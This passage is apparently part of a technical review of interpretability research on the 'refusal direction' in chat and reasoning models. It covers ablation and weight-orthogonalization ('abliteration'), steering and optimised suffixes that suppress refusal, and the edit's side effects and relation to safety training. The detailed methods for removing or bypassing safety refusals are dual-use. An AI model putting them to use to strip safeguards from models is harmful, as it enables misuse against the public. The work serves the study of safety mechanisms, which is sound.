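where the b's are perpendicular to one another. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, and every arrow in it has to work as a refusal direction. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The worst directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, and this happened sooner in the smaller Qwen models.

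Five perpendicular refusal directions need not be five separate mechanisms, because later layers can compute one direction from another. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a direction perpendicular to the difference in means, the component along the difference in means also shrank in later layers. Ablating the difference in means likewise shrank the component along the perpendicular direction. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

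Training vectors to meet this criterion produced several directions that suppressed refusal better than random ones did, though each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. Removing several independent directions together suppressed more refusal than removing only one. This is the best evidence that refusal has parallel routes. If so, no single independent direction is strictly necessary.

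Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their vectors towards the same example answers, which came from models with the difference in means already ablated or added, and they acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms can be. Training can also find vectors that disrupt refusal even though the model does not normally use them. To address this, they optimised suffixes that, when added to harmful prompts, reduced the activations' component along one of the independent directions. The model then complied 36% of the time, about as often as when they ablated that direction. Inputs can therefore affect the direction, but the optimisation also rewarded compliant answers, so some of the compliance may have nothing to do with the direction.

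In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues computed a separate difference in means for each of eleven sets of prompts, chosen to cover different reasons for refusing. The sets included harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, requests too incomplete to answer, and harmless requests that sound harmful. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusal of harmful and harmless prompts together. The addition test therefore cannot identify one direction as the refusal direction.

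Ablation did separate them. Removing the safety direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests and nearly eliminated over-refusal, but the model still declined roughly 30–50% of the requests that were incomplete, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as if it were human. By the formula above, removing a direction leaves 75% of the signal along another whose cosine similarity with it is 0.5, so much of the refusal should survive even if each kind had only one direction. Joad and colleagues also computed a single direction from a mixture of all eleven sets, and ablating it suppressed refusal broadly across the categories. Much of the refusal that survived removing the safety direction therefore seems to depend on which prompts were averaged to compute that direction.

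They explain the pattern with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Many refusal features were shared by several kinds of refusal, while others were specific to particular topics or styles. Adding any of the eleven directions would activate the shared features, which could explain why the effects were so similar.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, studied how many directions are enough to control refusal. They call a behaviour t-dimensional if control over it improves as they use more directions, up to t, and then levels off. They count only coherent answers as successes. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, control over safety refusals levelled off at one direction, although different extraction methods produced distinct vectors that worked about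 equally well. This is compatible with the cones, because one direction can be enough for control even when there are many to choose from.

Ablating a single direction also suppressed refusal when Wang and colleagues added an instruction to refuse harmful requests, so the strong effect of the system prompt in Llama-2 did not recur in these newer models. An instruction to refuse every request, harmful or not, was harder to overcome. Even five directions extracted from refusals of harmless requests did not reliably control such refusals. But the researchers ablated only in the middle third of the layers, so later layers could write the removed components back. This result is weaker evidence that the models can refuse by another route than a failure of the exact weight edit would be.

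### What the direction might represent

The dispute is also about what r means. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, by Marshall and colleagues, treats refusal as affine, meaning linear plus a constant. On this view, the component along r matters relative to a reference value that need not be zero. In the earlier two-coordinate example, ablation set this component to zero for both groups of prompts, a value typical of neither. Setting it to 1.4, the harmless average, would move the harmful centre onto the harmless centre and leave the harmless centre in place.

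Ablation sets the activation's component along r to zero, and this choice of value affects what the result can show about whether refusal requires that component. The model might stop refusing because it has lost a signal it needs, or because zero is an abnormal value that disrupts later layers. Arditi and colleagues checked harmless prompts to guard against gross disruption, but this does not establish that zero is neutral for harmful prompts. The affine view changes only where along r the neutral point lies, so it does not require additional refusal directions.

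Yamaguchi and colleagues cite *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) as showing that models can represent harmfulness and refusal separately. If the representation of harmfulness triggers the one for refusal, removing either should stop the model from refusing, so ablation alone cannot show which one r belongs to. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their directions could stand for "harm" or "danger", or might have no simple meaning. An edited model that complies may still represent the request as harmful.

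Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, separated refusal from subject matter more carefully than an ordinary difference in means does. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model cannot know, such as a fact about an invented person, and another asks for something unsafe. The other two are minimal rewordings of those prompts that the model should answer. Subtracting the activations on each rewording from those on the original prompt cancels much of the effect of topic and phrasing.

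Across six models, the direction for refusals due to lack of knowledge and the direction for safety refusals reached a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. If each were the causal direction for its own kind of refusal, removing one would leave about 37–51% of the signal along the other. A linear classifier trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that refusal is determined first and its grounds are specified in the last layers. They tested the directions by adding them, which generally increased refusal, though by very different amounts in different model families. This tests whether the directions can produce refusal, but leaves open whether either kind of refusal needs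 the part they share.

### Stopping refusal along other directions

Even a direction that is sufficient in ordinary conditions can fail when something else in the residual stream changes. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered two models towards a compliant persona, using a direction taken from each model's activations under instructions to be more or less compliant. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal of 313 harmful prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. But more than half of the steered answers were incoherent, and only 42% counted as bypassing refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusal fell less, from 69.0% to 31.9%.

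The persona direction had a cosine similarity of only −0.18 with r in Llama, so the steering did more than push back along r. When Zhong and Li also added r at an early layer, Llama still refused only 2.6% of the prompts. Adding r at two late layers restored refusal to 65.5%. They conclude that persona controls, late in the network, whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed.

The evidence for a gate at a particular depth is less persuasive. Projecting out the persona direction at layer 20 restored Llama's refusal to 96.8%, but Zhong and Li had added the direction at that same layer, so the projection largely undid their own intervention. The comparison at layer 22 is more informative. Projecting out the persona direction there restored refusal to 85.9%, while projecting out a random direction left it at 1.6%. At layer 24, projecting out the persona direction restored refusal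 to only 49.8%. This decline would also appear without a gate if the layers in between gradually spread the effect of the added direction into other directions.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found a similar effect with traits that have no obvious connection to refusal, such as openness and self-awareness. They measured how steering towards each trait changed the success of simple jailbreak prompts. For one of these prompts, a vector's cosine similarity with r predicted its effect, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95 in all but the smallest of six models. Vectors that pointed against r made the jailbreak succeed more often.

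Removing each vector's component along r shrank the average effect on attack success by only 11–25%, depending on the model, when it should have abolished the effect if r carried all of it. Li and colleagues suggest that other directions may also matter for safety, or that later layers may rebuild a component along r from what remains of the vector. Rebuilding cannot explain refusals that survive an exact weight edit, because no layer of the edited model can write along r.

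### Reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues found ablation less reliable in reasoning models. A reasoning model can decide whether to refuse at any point in its chain of thought, whereas a chat model that answers immediately has to decide by the time it begins its reply. The researchers extracted two directions from each reasoning model, one from the tokens at the end of the prompt and one from the tokens of the chain of thought, and found that the two generally had low cosine similarity. They scored answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance, on 487 held-out prompts that included borderline cases and on 24 that all four models normally refused.

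| Model | Refusal rate before | After, chain-of-thought direction | After, end-of-prompt direction | Mean score on the 24, chain-of-thought direction | Mean score on the 24, end-of-prompt direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 0.4% | 10.1% | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
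| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Ablation appears to remove refusal almost completely when measured by refusal rates, but much less completely when measured by the scores on the 24 firmly refused prompts. Part of the gap may come from how Yamaguchi and colleagues count refusals. They average the scores of repeated answers to a prompt and count it as refused if the average is below 0.4, so a prompt that the model still refuses half the time can count as no longer refused.

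A low score can result from unfinished output rather than refusal. With the end-of-prompt direction removed, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish 39.9% of its attempts on the 24 prompts, often because it fell into loops or gibberish, and every unfinished attempt scored zero. The finished attempts must have averaged about 0.94, so ablation had removed almost all refusal but had also broken much of the output. Qwen3-8B finished nearly all its attempts and still averaged only 0.60, so unfinished attempts cannot explain its low score.

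A chain of thought gives a model a way to refuse that it lacks when it answers at once, because each token it writes becomes part of its input. If the chain states that a request breaks the rules, the model can use that statement in later steps through directions other than r, even when ablation is exact. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that fixing a particular chain made the outcome much more predictable. In the distilled Llama model, the outcome for some prompts depended only on the chain's first sentence, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could consistently lead to opposite outcomes. The decision formed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies in its chain of thought.

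*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the chain of thought affects refusal in the same distilled Llama model. Steering the activations reversed 39% of refusals with the original chain of thought and 70% without any, so the original text had been reinforcing refusal. When the model wrote a new chain of thought under steering, 94% of refusals were reversed. Keeping that new chain of thought but switching the steering off retained 48% of the effect.

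## What else does the edit damage?

A carefully chosen edit does little harm to a chat model's scores on most tests of ability. Arditi and colleagues ran their 13 models on several public benchmarks before and after editing the weights. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average change | Range | Models that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | −0.5 | −2.0 to +0.2 | 9 of 13 |
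| ARC | school science | −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.7 | 9 of 13 |
| GSM8K | school maths word problems | −0.8 | −6.3 to +1.5 | 10 of 13 |
| TruthfulQA | questions that invite a popular falsehood | −3.2 | −5.9 to −1.0 | 13 of 13 |

Most of the changes on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K are too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception is Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K. Without it, the average loss on GSM8K would be only 0.3 points. Yi 34B also lost 1.4 points on MMLU. Every model's score fell on TruthfulQA, whereas noise would have raised some of them.

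### Why TruthfulQA scores fall

Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA has many questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, subjects close to those that models refuse to discuss. One question is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, whereas the edited version answered that there was no definitive proof but listed reasons why a government might hide the truth. Arditi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning away a model's safeguards lowered its TruthfulQA score.

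This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The score in the table comes from a multiple-choice version of the test, which compares the probabilities that a model assigns to true and false answers. The model cannot refuse in this format, so losing refusals cannot lower the score directly. The edit must also have changed the relative probabilities of true and false answers. Scores by category would help test whether closeness to refusal explains the drop. If it does, the drop should be large for conspiracies and stereotypes and nearly absent for topics such as proverbs.

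The edit may have removed knowledge from the model, or the model may still have the knowledge and answer differently. The only direct test comes from a weak source, *what abliteration actually costs and why kl won't tell you*, a post that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against AI-written text. The post describes training a simple classifier to separate true statements from false ones using a Qwen model's activations. After the edit, the classifier's accuracy hardly changed, going from 87.3% to 86.7%, but the share of questions on which the model preferred the true answer fell from 49.9% to 46.3%. When the model wrote its own answers, the share containing a falsehood rose from 18.6% to 30.6%. A Llama model showed a smaller rise, and a Gemma model showed none. If these figures are right, the information was still in the activations and the edit changed how the model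 used it.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found the same contrast between benchmarks. The edited model's scores changed by at most one point on MMLU and two other tests but fell by 7.1 points on TruthfulQA. The edit also improved summaries, because the edited model kept crucial details of an offence that the original model sometimes left out.

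### How the choice of direction hides damage

These results are partly built into the method. One of the tests for choosing a direction was that removing it must barely change the model's response to harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues measured this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token t, and P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after the removal. The divergence is zero if nothing changes. They rejected every candidate with a high average divergence, and only then ran the benchmarks on the edit that used the best survivor. The benchmarks therefore show that each model has at least one direction whose removal suppresses refusal cheaply. They say much less about what it costs to remove an arbitrary direction that suppresses refusal.

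A model isn't guaranteed to have a refusal direction that can be removed with little other damage, so finding one is still informative. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, searched for one in Gemma 3 12B, but no candidate met their criteria, even after they relaxed the limit on KL divergence. They edited the model anyway. The edit barely increased compliance with harmful requests, and they concluded that it also removed a good deal of benign behaviour. Yet the model's MMLU score stayed within about two points of the original, so a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that an edit did little other damage.

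A low KL divergence is also weak evidence that the edit did little damage. Arditi and colleagues computed it on 32 ordinary prompts, and only for the first token of the answer. An edit can also change the model's answer while the divergence stays small, if the model was nearly undecided. For example, if a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 and the edit swaps them, the preferred answer changes but the divergence is only 0.02. For comparison, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports a divergence of 0.10 for another edited version of Gemma 3 12B. That model's scores on general tasks fell by a relative 12.3% on average, and by 27.8% on GPQA Diamond, a small set of very hard science questions.

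The divergence also doesn't predict damage well among the directions that Arditi and colleagues selected. Llama-2 13B had the highest divergence of the 13 models, 0.092, but lost only 0.3 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on TruthfulQA. Yi 6B had half that divergence but the largest TruthfulQA loss. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) covers a wider range of edits and models, and reports GSM8K changes from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81.

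### Decisions with nothing to refuse

Benchmarks of ability can also miss changes in disposition, such as how optimistic or confident a model is when the evidence is inconclusive. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested for such changes by having models predict whether share prices would rise or fall. Over a week this is close to a coin flip, so skill should make almost no difference. If two models consistently disagree when given the same evidence, they differ in disposition.

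The study compared the original versions of two models, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, with edited versions from a single publisher. Each of the four models judged 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange five times for each of 18 weeks, making 21,600 decisions in total. The models received the same analysts' briefs and the same transcript of a debate, fixed in advance. Each decision included a direction, a time horizon, a confidence between 0 and 1, and an explanation with one sentence of self-criticism. The original models never refused in their 10,800 decisions, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

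The table gives the edited model's result minus the original's. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals that treat weeks, not individual decisions, as independent.

| Measure | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that the price will rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 words (7.1 to 7.7) |
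| Words of doubt, per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |
| Words of concession, such as "although", per 100 | +1.39 (1.31 to 1.48) | +1.00 (0.88 to 1.12) |
| Share of decisions with a one-week horizon | −0.2 points (−0.5 to 0.0) | −42.0 points (−46.5 to −37.5) |

The rise in optimism is the strongest result, because Fafuła registered that hypothesis before collecting the data. The Warsaw market rose by 15.4% during the study, but both versions of each model were forecasting the same market, and the edited versions were also more optimistic than the originals in weeks when it fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. The extra optimism did not make the forecasts more skilful. The edited Gemma did better than the original in rising weeks and worse in falling ones, as expected from a model that simply predicts a rise more often.

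The other results are less certain. Fafuła also predicted that the edited models would report very low confidence less often, but almost no answers from any model fell in that range. The list of doubt words was compiled after the experiment, so Fafuła treats the result based on it as exploratory. The finding that edited models give longer answers has some independent support. An IT practitioner who informally tried the edited model in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* also found it wordier.

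The results could also mean that the edited models were worse at the task, or freer to say what the originals had held back. All four models gave every answer in the required format, and Qwen's two versions followed the instructions equally well on every check, although their dispositions differed greatly. Gemma did get a little vaguer, as the share of its answers that named a concrete event or price that would change its mind fell from 95% to 85%. Fafuła argues that if the edit freed models to speak, confidence should have risen in both families, but it fell in Gemma. However, Gemma's average confidence fell by less than 0.01. The better evidence is that the share of its answers with confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%, though Fafuła chose that threshold after seeing the data.

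Fafuła took unusual care to rule out technical differences. An earlier pilot had seemed to show that the edit removes doubt, but it compared two versions of a model that had been compressed with different software. With uncompressed models, Gemma's stated confidence fell after the edit. Fafuła then noticed that an outdated formatting file was garbling the edited Gemma's instructions, discarded all of that model's answers and collected them again.

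Fafuła did not test an edit of similar size along a random direction, so any edit that large might cause similar shifts. Fafuła attributes the opposite changes in confidence to differences between the two original models, but the publisher's exact procedure is not public, and the edits may have differed in strength or in which layers they changed. All the decisions came from one task, in Polish, with the model playing a fund's research director, so the extra optimism might be a general agreeableness that has little to do with finance.

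### What models report about themselves

Removing refusal directions can also improve a model's performance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether models can detect tampering with their own activations. In each trial, a vector for a concept such as "bread" was added to the residual stream, and the model was asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Ablating Gemma 3 27B's refusal directions raised the share of trials in which it reported an injected thought from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share in which it named the right concept from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms, when nothing had been injected, rose from 0% to 7.3%.

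The paper's explanation is that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this denial shares a mechanism with refusal. In support of this, fine-tuning models to affirm such states also made them detect more injections. Ablating the refusal direction also improved detection in four other models. Across all five, each model's best gain was between 14.6 and 58.2 points after subtracting false alarms. Ablating random directions of matched size mostly did not help, so the gains are unlikely to come just from disturbing the model.

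However, this intervention differs from the standard weight edit. The researchers ablated a separate direction at every layer and tuned the strengths for Gemma to balance compliance against coherence. They also had to inject the concepts at a reduced strength because the ablated Gemma became incoherent at higher strengths. The result therefore shows that refusal directions affect more than refusal, but not how large the effect of removing a single direction would be.

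Nguyen and colleagues did use the weight edit, and found that it made another kind of self-report worse. They forced models to begin a harmful answer, let them finish it, and then asked whether they had meant to say it. They measured how much more often a model said it had intended its ordinary answers than its forced ones. For Qwen3-14B, this gap was 74.1 points before the edit. Afterwards, it was within 6 points of zero in all six models they edited. Most of the edited models now claimed the forced answers as their own more often.

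Editing along random directions also narrowed the gap in the four smaller models. In Qwen3-14B, it did so about as much as removing the refusal direction. In the other three, removing the refusal direction narrowed the gap more than any of the ten random directions did, most clearly in Gemma 3 27B. On the full set of prompts, that model's gap averaged 17.6 points after random edits, close to its original value, but was 2.4 points after the refusal direction was removed. Neither kind of edit changed MMLU scores by more than 2.1 points. Some behaviours thus seem sensitive to almost any change in the weights, even when scores on factual questions hardly change. This is why the lack of a random control matters in the stock-market study.

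### How removing a direction can affect other behaviour

Let w be one row, written as a column, of a matrix through which a later layer reads the residual stream. If we ignore normalisation, directional ablation changes what this row reads from the stream x by

wᵀx′ − wᵀx = −(wᵀr)(rᵀx)

The change is zero unless the layer reads along r and the stream has a component along r. If m is the average of rᵀx over harmless prompts, the change splits into two parts:

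−(wᵀr)m − (wᵀr)(rᵀx − m)

The part with m alone is the same for every prompt. The rest varies with the prompt, and the layer can no longer read that information. In the earlier two-coordinate example, r was (0.6, 0.8) and m was 1.4. A row w = (1, 0) has wᵀr = 0.6, so the part with m lowers the row's reading by 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84 on every prompt. On a harmless prompt whose component along r is 2.0, the rest lowers the reading by a further 0.6 × (2.0 − 1.4) = 0.36.

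The constant part can do damage by itself, because it moves the stream to values that later layers seldom received in training. Arditi and colleagues illustrate this by comparing ablation with subtracting the whole difference in means at one layer, which suppresses refusal about as well. In the example, ablation moves the harmless centre by 1.4 along r, while subtraction moves it by 5, well past zero. Arditi and colleagues measured each altered model's loss on answers that the original model had written. For Llama-3 8B, this loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation and to 0.441 under subtraction, and subtraction gave a higher loss than ablation in all 13 models. Almost any change to a model raises its loss on its own answers, though, so this loss measures distance from the original model and not necessarily harm.

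A constant shift would push every decision the same way, which could explain why Fafuła found extra optimism in 16 of the 18 weeks in each family. It could also explain the opposite changes in confidence, because the sign of the shift depends on wᵀr, and for the layers that produce a confidence figure, wᵀr need not have the same sign in two different models.

The part of the component along r that varies between prompts matters if it carries information about something besides refusal. It can, because r is estimated from a difference in means, which may mix the causal direction with directions for caution, uncertainty or harmful subject matter. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found some overlap of this kind in Qwen3-4B. They computed one direction from harmful requests, another from questions about facts unavailable to the model, and a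 third from ambiguous questions, using prompts matched to differ only in the relevant phrase. At the layers where steering worked best, the direction for harmful requests had a cosine similarity of 0.19 with the one for unavailable facts and 0.09 with the one for ambiguity.

When Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for harmful requests, the model began to answer questions it should have declined. When asked who played an invented film character, it originally failed to recall any such character, but after the subtraction it named a fictional actress. A lower threshold for answering would also be consistent with the fall in TruthfulQA scores. But subtracting a large multiple of a direction is a stronger intervention than removing it. At a cosine similarity of 0.19, removing one direction leaves 96% of the signal along the other, so the overlap could explain only a small side effect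 of the weight edit.

Even with a perfect estimate of r, the edit could have side effects if several parts of the model use the same signal. Suppose the component along r represents danger. One later layer might use it to start a refusal, another to add a warning, and a third to produce doubt about a suspicious premise. Removing the signal would change all three behaviours, even though r represents only danger. The study of injected thoughts suggests that refusing a request and denying an inner state also depend on a shared signal.

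### Which measurements would separate the explanations

To test for a constant shift, one could follow the affine view of refusal and set the component along r to its average on harmless prompts instead of zero. One would have to compute this average separately for each layer and kind of token. If refusal stayed suppressed and the side effects disappeared, the side effects would have come from setting the component to zero, and the direction itself would correspond quite cleanly to refusal. A random direction is a useful control only if removing it displaces the residual stream by the same distance. Removing a random direction usually displaces the stream much less, because the stream has only a small component along most directions.

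If the side effects remain, the next step is to measure how far r overlaps with the direction for the affected trait. Fafuła suggests projecting r onto an axis from caution to optimism in each model, to see whether the sign of the projection predicts the change in behaviour. *what abliteration actually costs and why kl won't tell you* proposes the same for the direction that separates true statements from false ones. Overlap would only be a correlation, so a stronger test would remove the trait's direction from r and repeat the edit with what is left. If the model then showed its original caution or truthfulness but still did not refuse, that would mean the two behaviours have separate directions and the estimate of r had mixed them.

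Some evidence suggests that part of the damage comes from a poor estimate of the refusal direction. According to the same post, Wollschläger and colleagues, who trained their directions instead of averaging activations, reduced the drop in TruthfulQA performance by about 40%. The remaining 60% might come from errors that are still in the trained directions, or from a signal that refusal and truthfulness share.

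Testing for a shared signal requires intervening on the layers that read it. One could remove the component along r from the stream but restore it in the input to a few chosen layers. If restoring it to some layers brought back caution but not refusal, the two behaviours would depend on one signal read by different layers. No direction in the residual stream could then separate them, however well researchers estimated it, and a clean edit would have to change the layers that read the signal rather than the matrices that write it. If every choice of layers restored both behaviours or neither, refusal and caution would probably be a single mechanism in that model, and it would be arbitrary to call one a side effect of the other.

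## Does the edit reverse what safety training did to the weights?

The edit does not reverse safety training. It removes everything the model writes along the refusal direction, including what it wrote there before safety training, and leaves safety training's other changes in place. The edit's success does not imply that safety training consisted of adding one direction.

### What a true reversal would subtract

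The safety delta, or the change that safety training makes to the weights, is

D = W_chat − W_base

A true reversal subtracts D and gives back W_base. Weight orthogonalization subtracts something else. Since W_chat = W_base + D, it subtracts

r rᵀW_chat = r rᵀW_base + r rᵀD

The first term is what the base matrix writes along r, which a reversal would keep. The second is the part of D along r, and the edit leaves the rest of D in the model. Suppose that, for some input, the base matrix writes 3 units along r and safety training adds 1. The edit removes all 4 units, while a reversal would remove only the 1 that safety training added. The edited matrix then writes 0 units along r, which is further from the base model's 3 than the chat model's 4 was.

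The same comparison works for a whole matrix. If ‖·‖² stands for the sum of the squared entries, then

‖W_edited − W_base‖² = ‖D‖² − ‖rᵀD‖² + ‖rᵀW_base‖²

The edit brings a matrix closer to its base version only if the fine-tuning change along the refusal direction, ‖rᵀD‖, is larger than the base matrix's component along that direction, ‖rᵀW_base‖. Fine-tuning usually changes weights by a small fraction of their size, so the edit probably moves most matrices away from the base model.

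The model's behaviour overshoots in the same way. Removing the refusal direction from the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its refusal rate to 1%, below the 21% that Du and colleagues measured in the base version. A reversal would have brought the rate back to 21%.

The edited model also keeps most of what post-training taught it. D covers the whole of post-training, so subtracting it would restore the base model, which is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. When Arditi and colleagues edited Llama-3 8B, its answers to harmless requests were often identical to the original model's. It could still produce a stock refusal when they asked it to repeat one. When they asked which of five requests it should reject, it chose the same three as the original model, although its reasons made little sense. These are single examples, but the behavior they show is very different from a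 base model's. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found refusals of incomplete or impossible requests after ablation, which are probably another remnant of post-training.

### How much of the delta lies along the refusal direction?

A natural measure of how closely the edit matches safety training is the share of D's squared norm that lies along r:

share = ‖rᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²

If r is (0.6, 0.8) and D has rows (3, 0) and (4, 1), then rᵀD is (5, 0.8), and the share is 25.64 / 26, or about 99%. Almost all of the change from safety training would then be in the writing along r. For a random direction in a stream of d dimensions, the share averages 1/d, which is 0.024% when d is 4,096. A share of 1% would be about forty times that average, but the edit would still leave 99% of the delta in place.

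Researchers do not seem to have published this share for a refusal direction. One reason to expect it to exceed chance is that *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that gradient updates from training on refusals overlap with the refusal directions more than updates from other targets do. But D is the sum of many small gradient steps, most of them on data unrelated to refusal.

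Even an exact figure would need careful reading, because safety training can strengthen the signal along r without changing the matrix that writes it. Let t be the input to a writing matrix. The amount that the matrix writes along r changes by

rᵀW_chat t_chat − rᵀW_base t_base = rᵀD t_chat + rᵀW_base (t_chat − t_base)

The first term on the right comes from the change to this matrix. The second comes from a change in its input, which earlier parts of the model cause. For example, suppose a matrix writes 3 units along r for each unit of some input. Safety training changes only earlier layers, so that harmful prompts now produce 2 units of that input instead of 1. The signal doubles from 3 to 6 although this matrix has not changed, and the edit removes all 6 units.

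Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a similar measurement for a different weight change in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. They compared the chat version of Llama-2 7B with a copy that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical text. At one middle layer, the fine-tuned copy wrote about a quarter less along the refusal direction on harmful prompts. Nearly all of this loss came from changes in the layer's inputs rather than in its own weights. If safety training strengthens the refusal signal in the same way, mainly by changing layers' inputs, D could have a tiny share along r even at the layers where the signal grew most. However, the result covers only one layer of one model, and Chhabra and colleagues did not trace the loss further back.

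Subtracting only r rᵀD from each writing matrix would be a more informative test than the share. This would restore the base model's component along r and keep every other change from safety training. In the first example, it would remove 1 unit and keep 3. If refusal then fell as far as it does after the full edit, refusal would depend on the change safety training made along r. If refusal survived, the component from pretraining would be enough for the rest of the chat model to produce refusals.

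### Cutting a path does not show who built it

Removing r from the chat model would stop refusal under either of two training histories. In the first, the model learns during pretraining to write a signal for harmful content along r, perhaps because recognising such content helps to predict text. Safety training then adds nothing to what the writing matrices write along r. It changes only a later layer, which learns to read the signal and start a refusal. In the second, the base model writes nothing along r, and safety training creates both the signal and the layer that reads it.

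Lee and colleagues studied a similar problem in 2024, examining how direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferences between answers, makes it less toxic. According to Du and colleagues' summary, the vectors that promote toxic text remained in the model, and training added offsets, distributed across the network, that bypassed them. In that case, the trained behaviour depended on components that training had not created. Finding out whether the same is true of refusal requires examining the model before safety training.

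### Was the direction there before safety training?

Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal directions of four chat models in their base versions. They ran both versions of each model on harmful and harmless instructions and measured the cosine similarity between each activation and the chat model's refusal direction, r. In both versions, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They concluded that the representation already exists in base models and that safety training repurposes it.

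The measurement shows that base models distinguish the two kinds of instruction along r, but not that they use the distinction to refuse. The experiments by Kissane and colleagues are stronger evidence that they do, because ablating the chat model's direction almost eliminated refusal in two of their three base models.

The reverse transfer, from base model to chat model, mostly failed in Du and colleagues' experiments, but the full results are more mixed. The table shows how often each tuned model refused.

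| Tuned model | Harmful prompts, unchanged | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless prompts, unchanged | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's chat version | 98% | 1% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu 3 | 99% | 79% | 99% | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 3% | 68% | 27% |

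Removing the base direction from Qwen's chat model had most of the effect of removing the chat model's own direction, and adding the base direction to Tulu 3 made it refuse most harmless prompts. The base direction clearly failed to transfer in both tests only for Gemma and Meta's version of Llama.

These results are compatible with those of Arditi and colleagues. The chat model's direction r can separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base model even if the base model's own difference in means mostly reflects subject matter. For example, suppose r is (0, 1) and the base model's averages for harmful and harmless prompts differ by (10, 2), where the first coordinate reflects subject matter and has no influence on refusal. If the standard deviation along r is 0.5, the averages are four standard deviations apart in that direction, so r separates the prompts well. But the difference in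 means has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with r, so removing the direction of that difference from the chat model would leave 96% of the signal along r.

The base direction may have captured refusal poorly even in the model it came from. When Du and colleagues removed it from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate fell only from 21% to 17%.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* makes the most direct case that safety training builds the direction. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the base and chat models' refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.155. Two unrelated directions would typically reach 0.012, and a stricter comparison that accounts for how the model's activations vary gave an upper range of 0.070. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 checkpoints from the last stage of pretraining, so the base model was not moving toward the later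 direction. The paper describes refusal as newly built in post-training, with a weak precursor.

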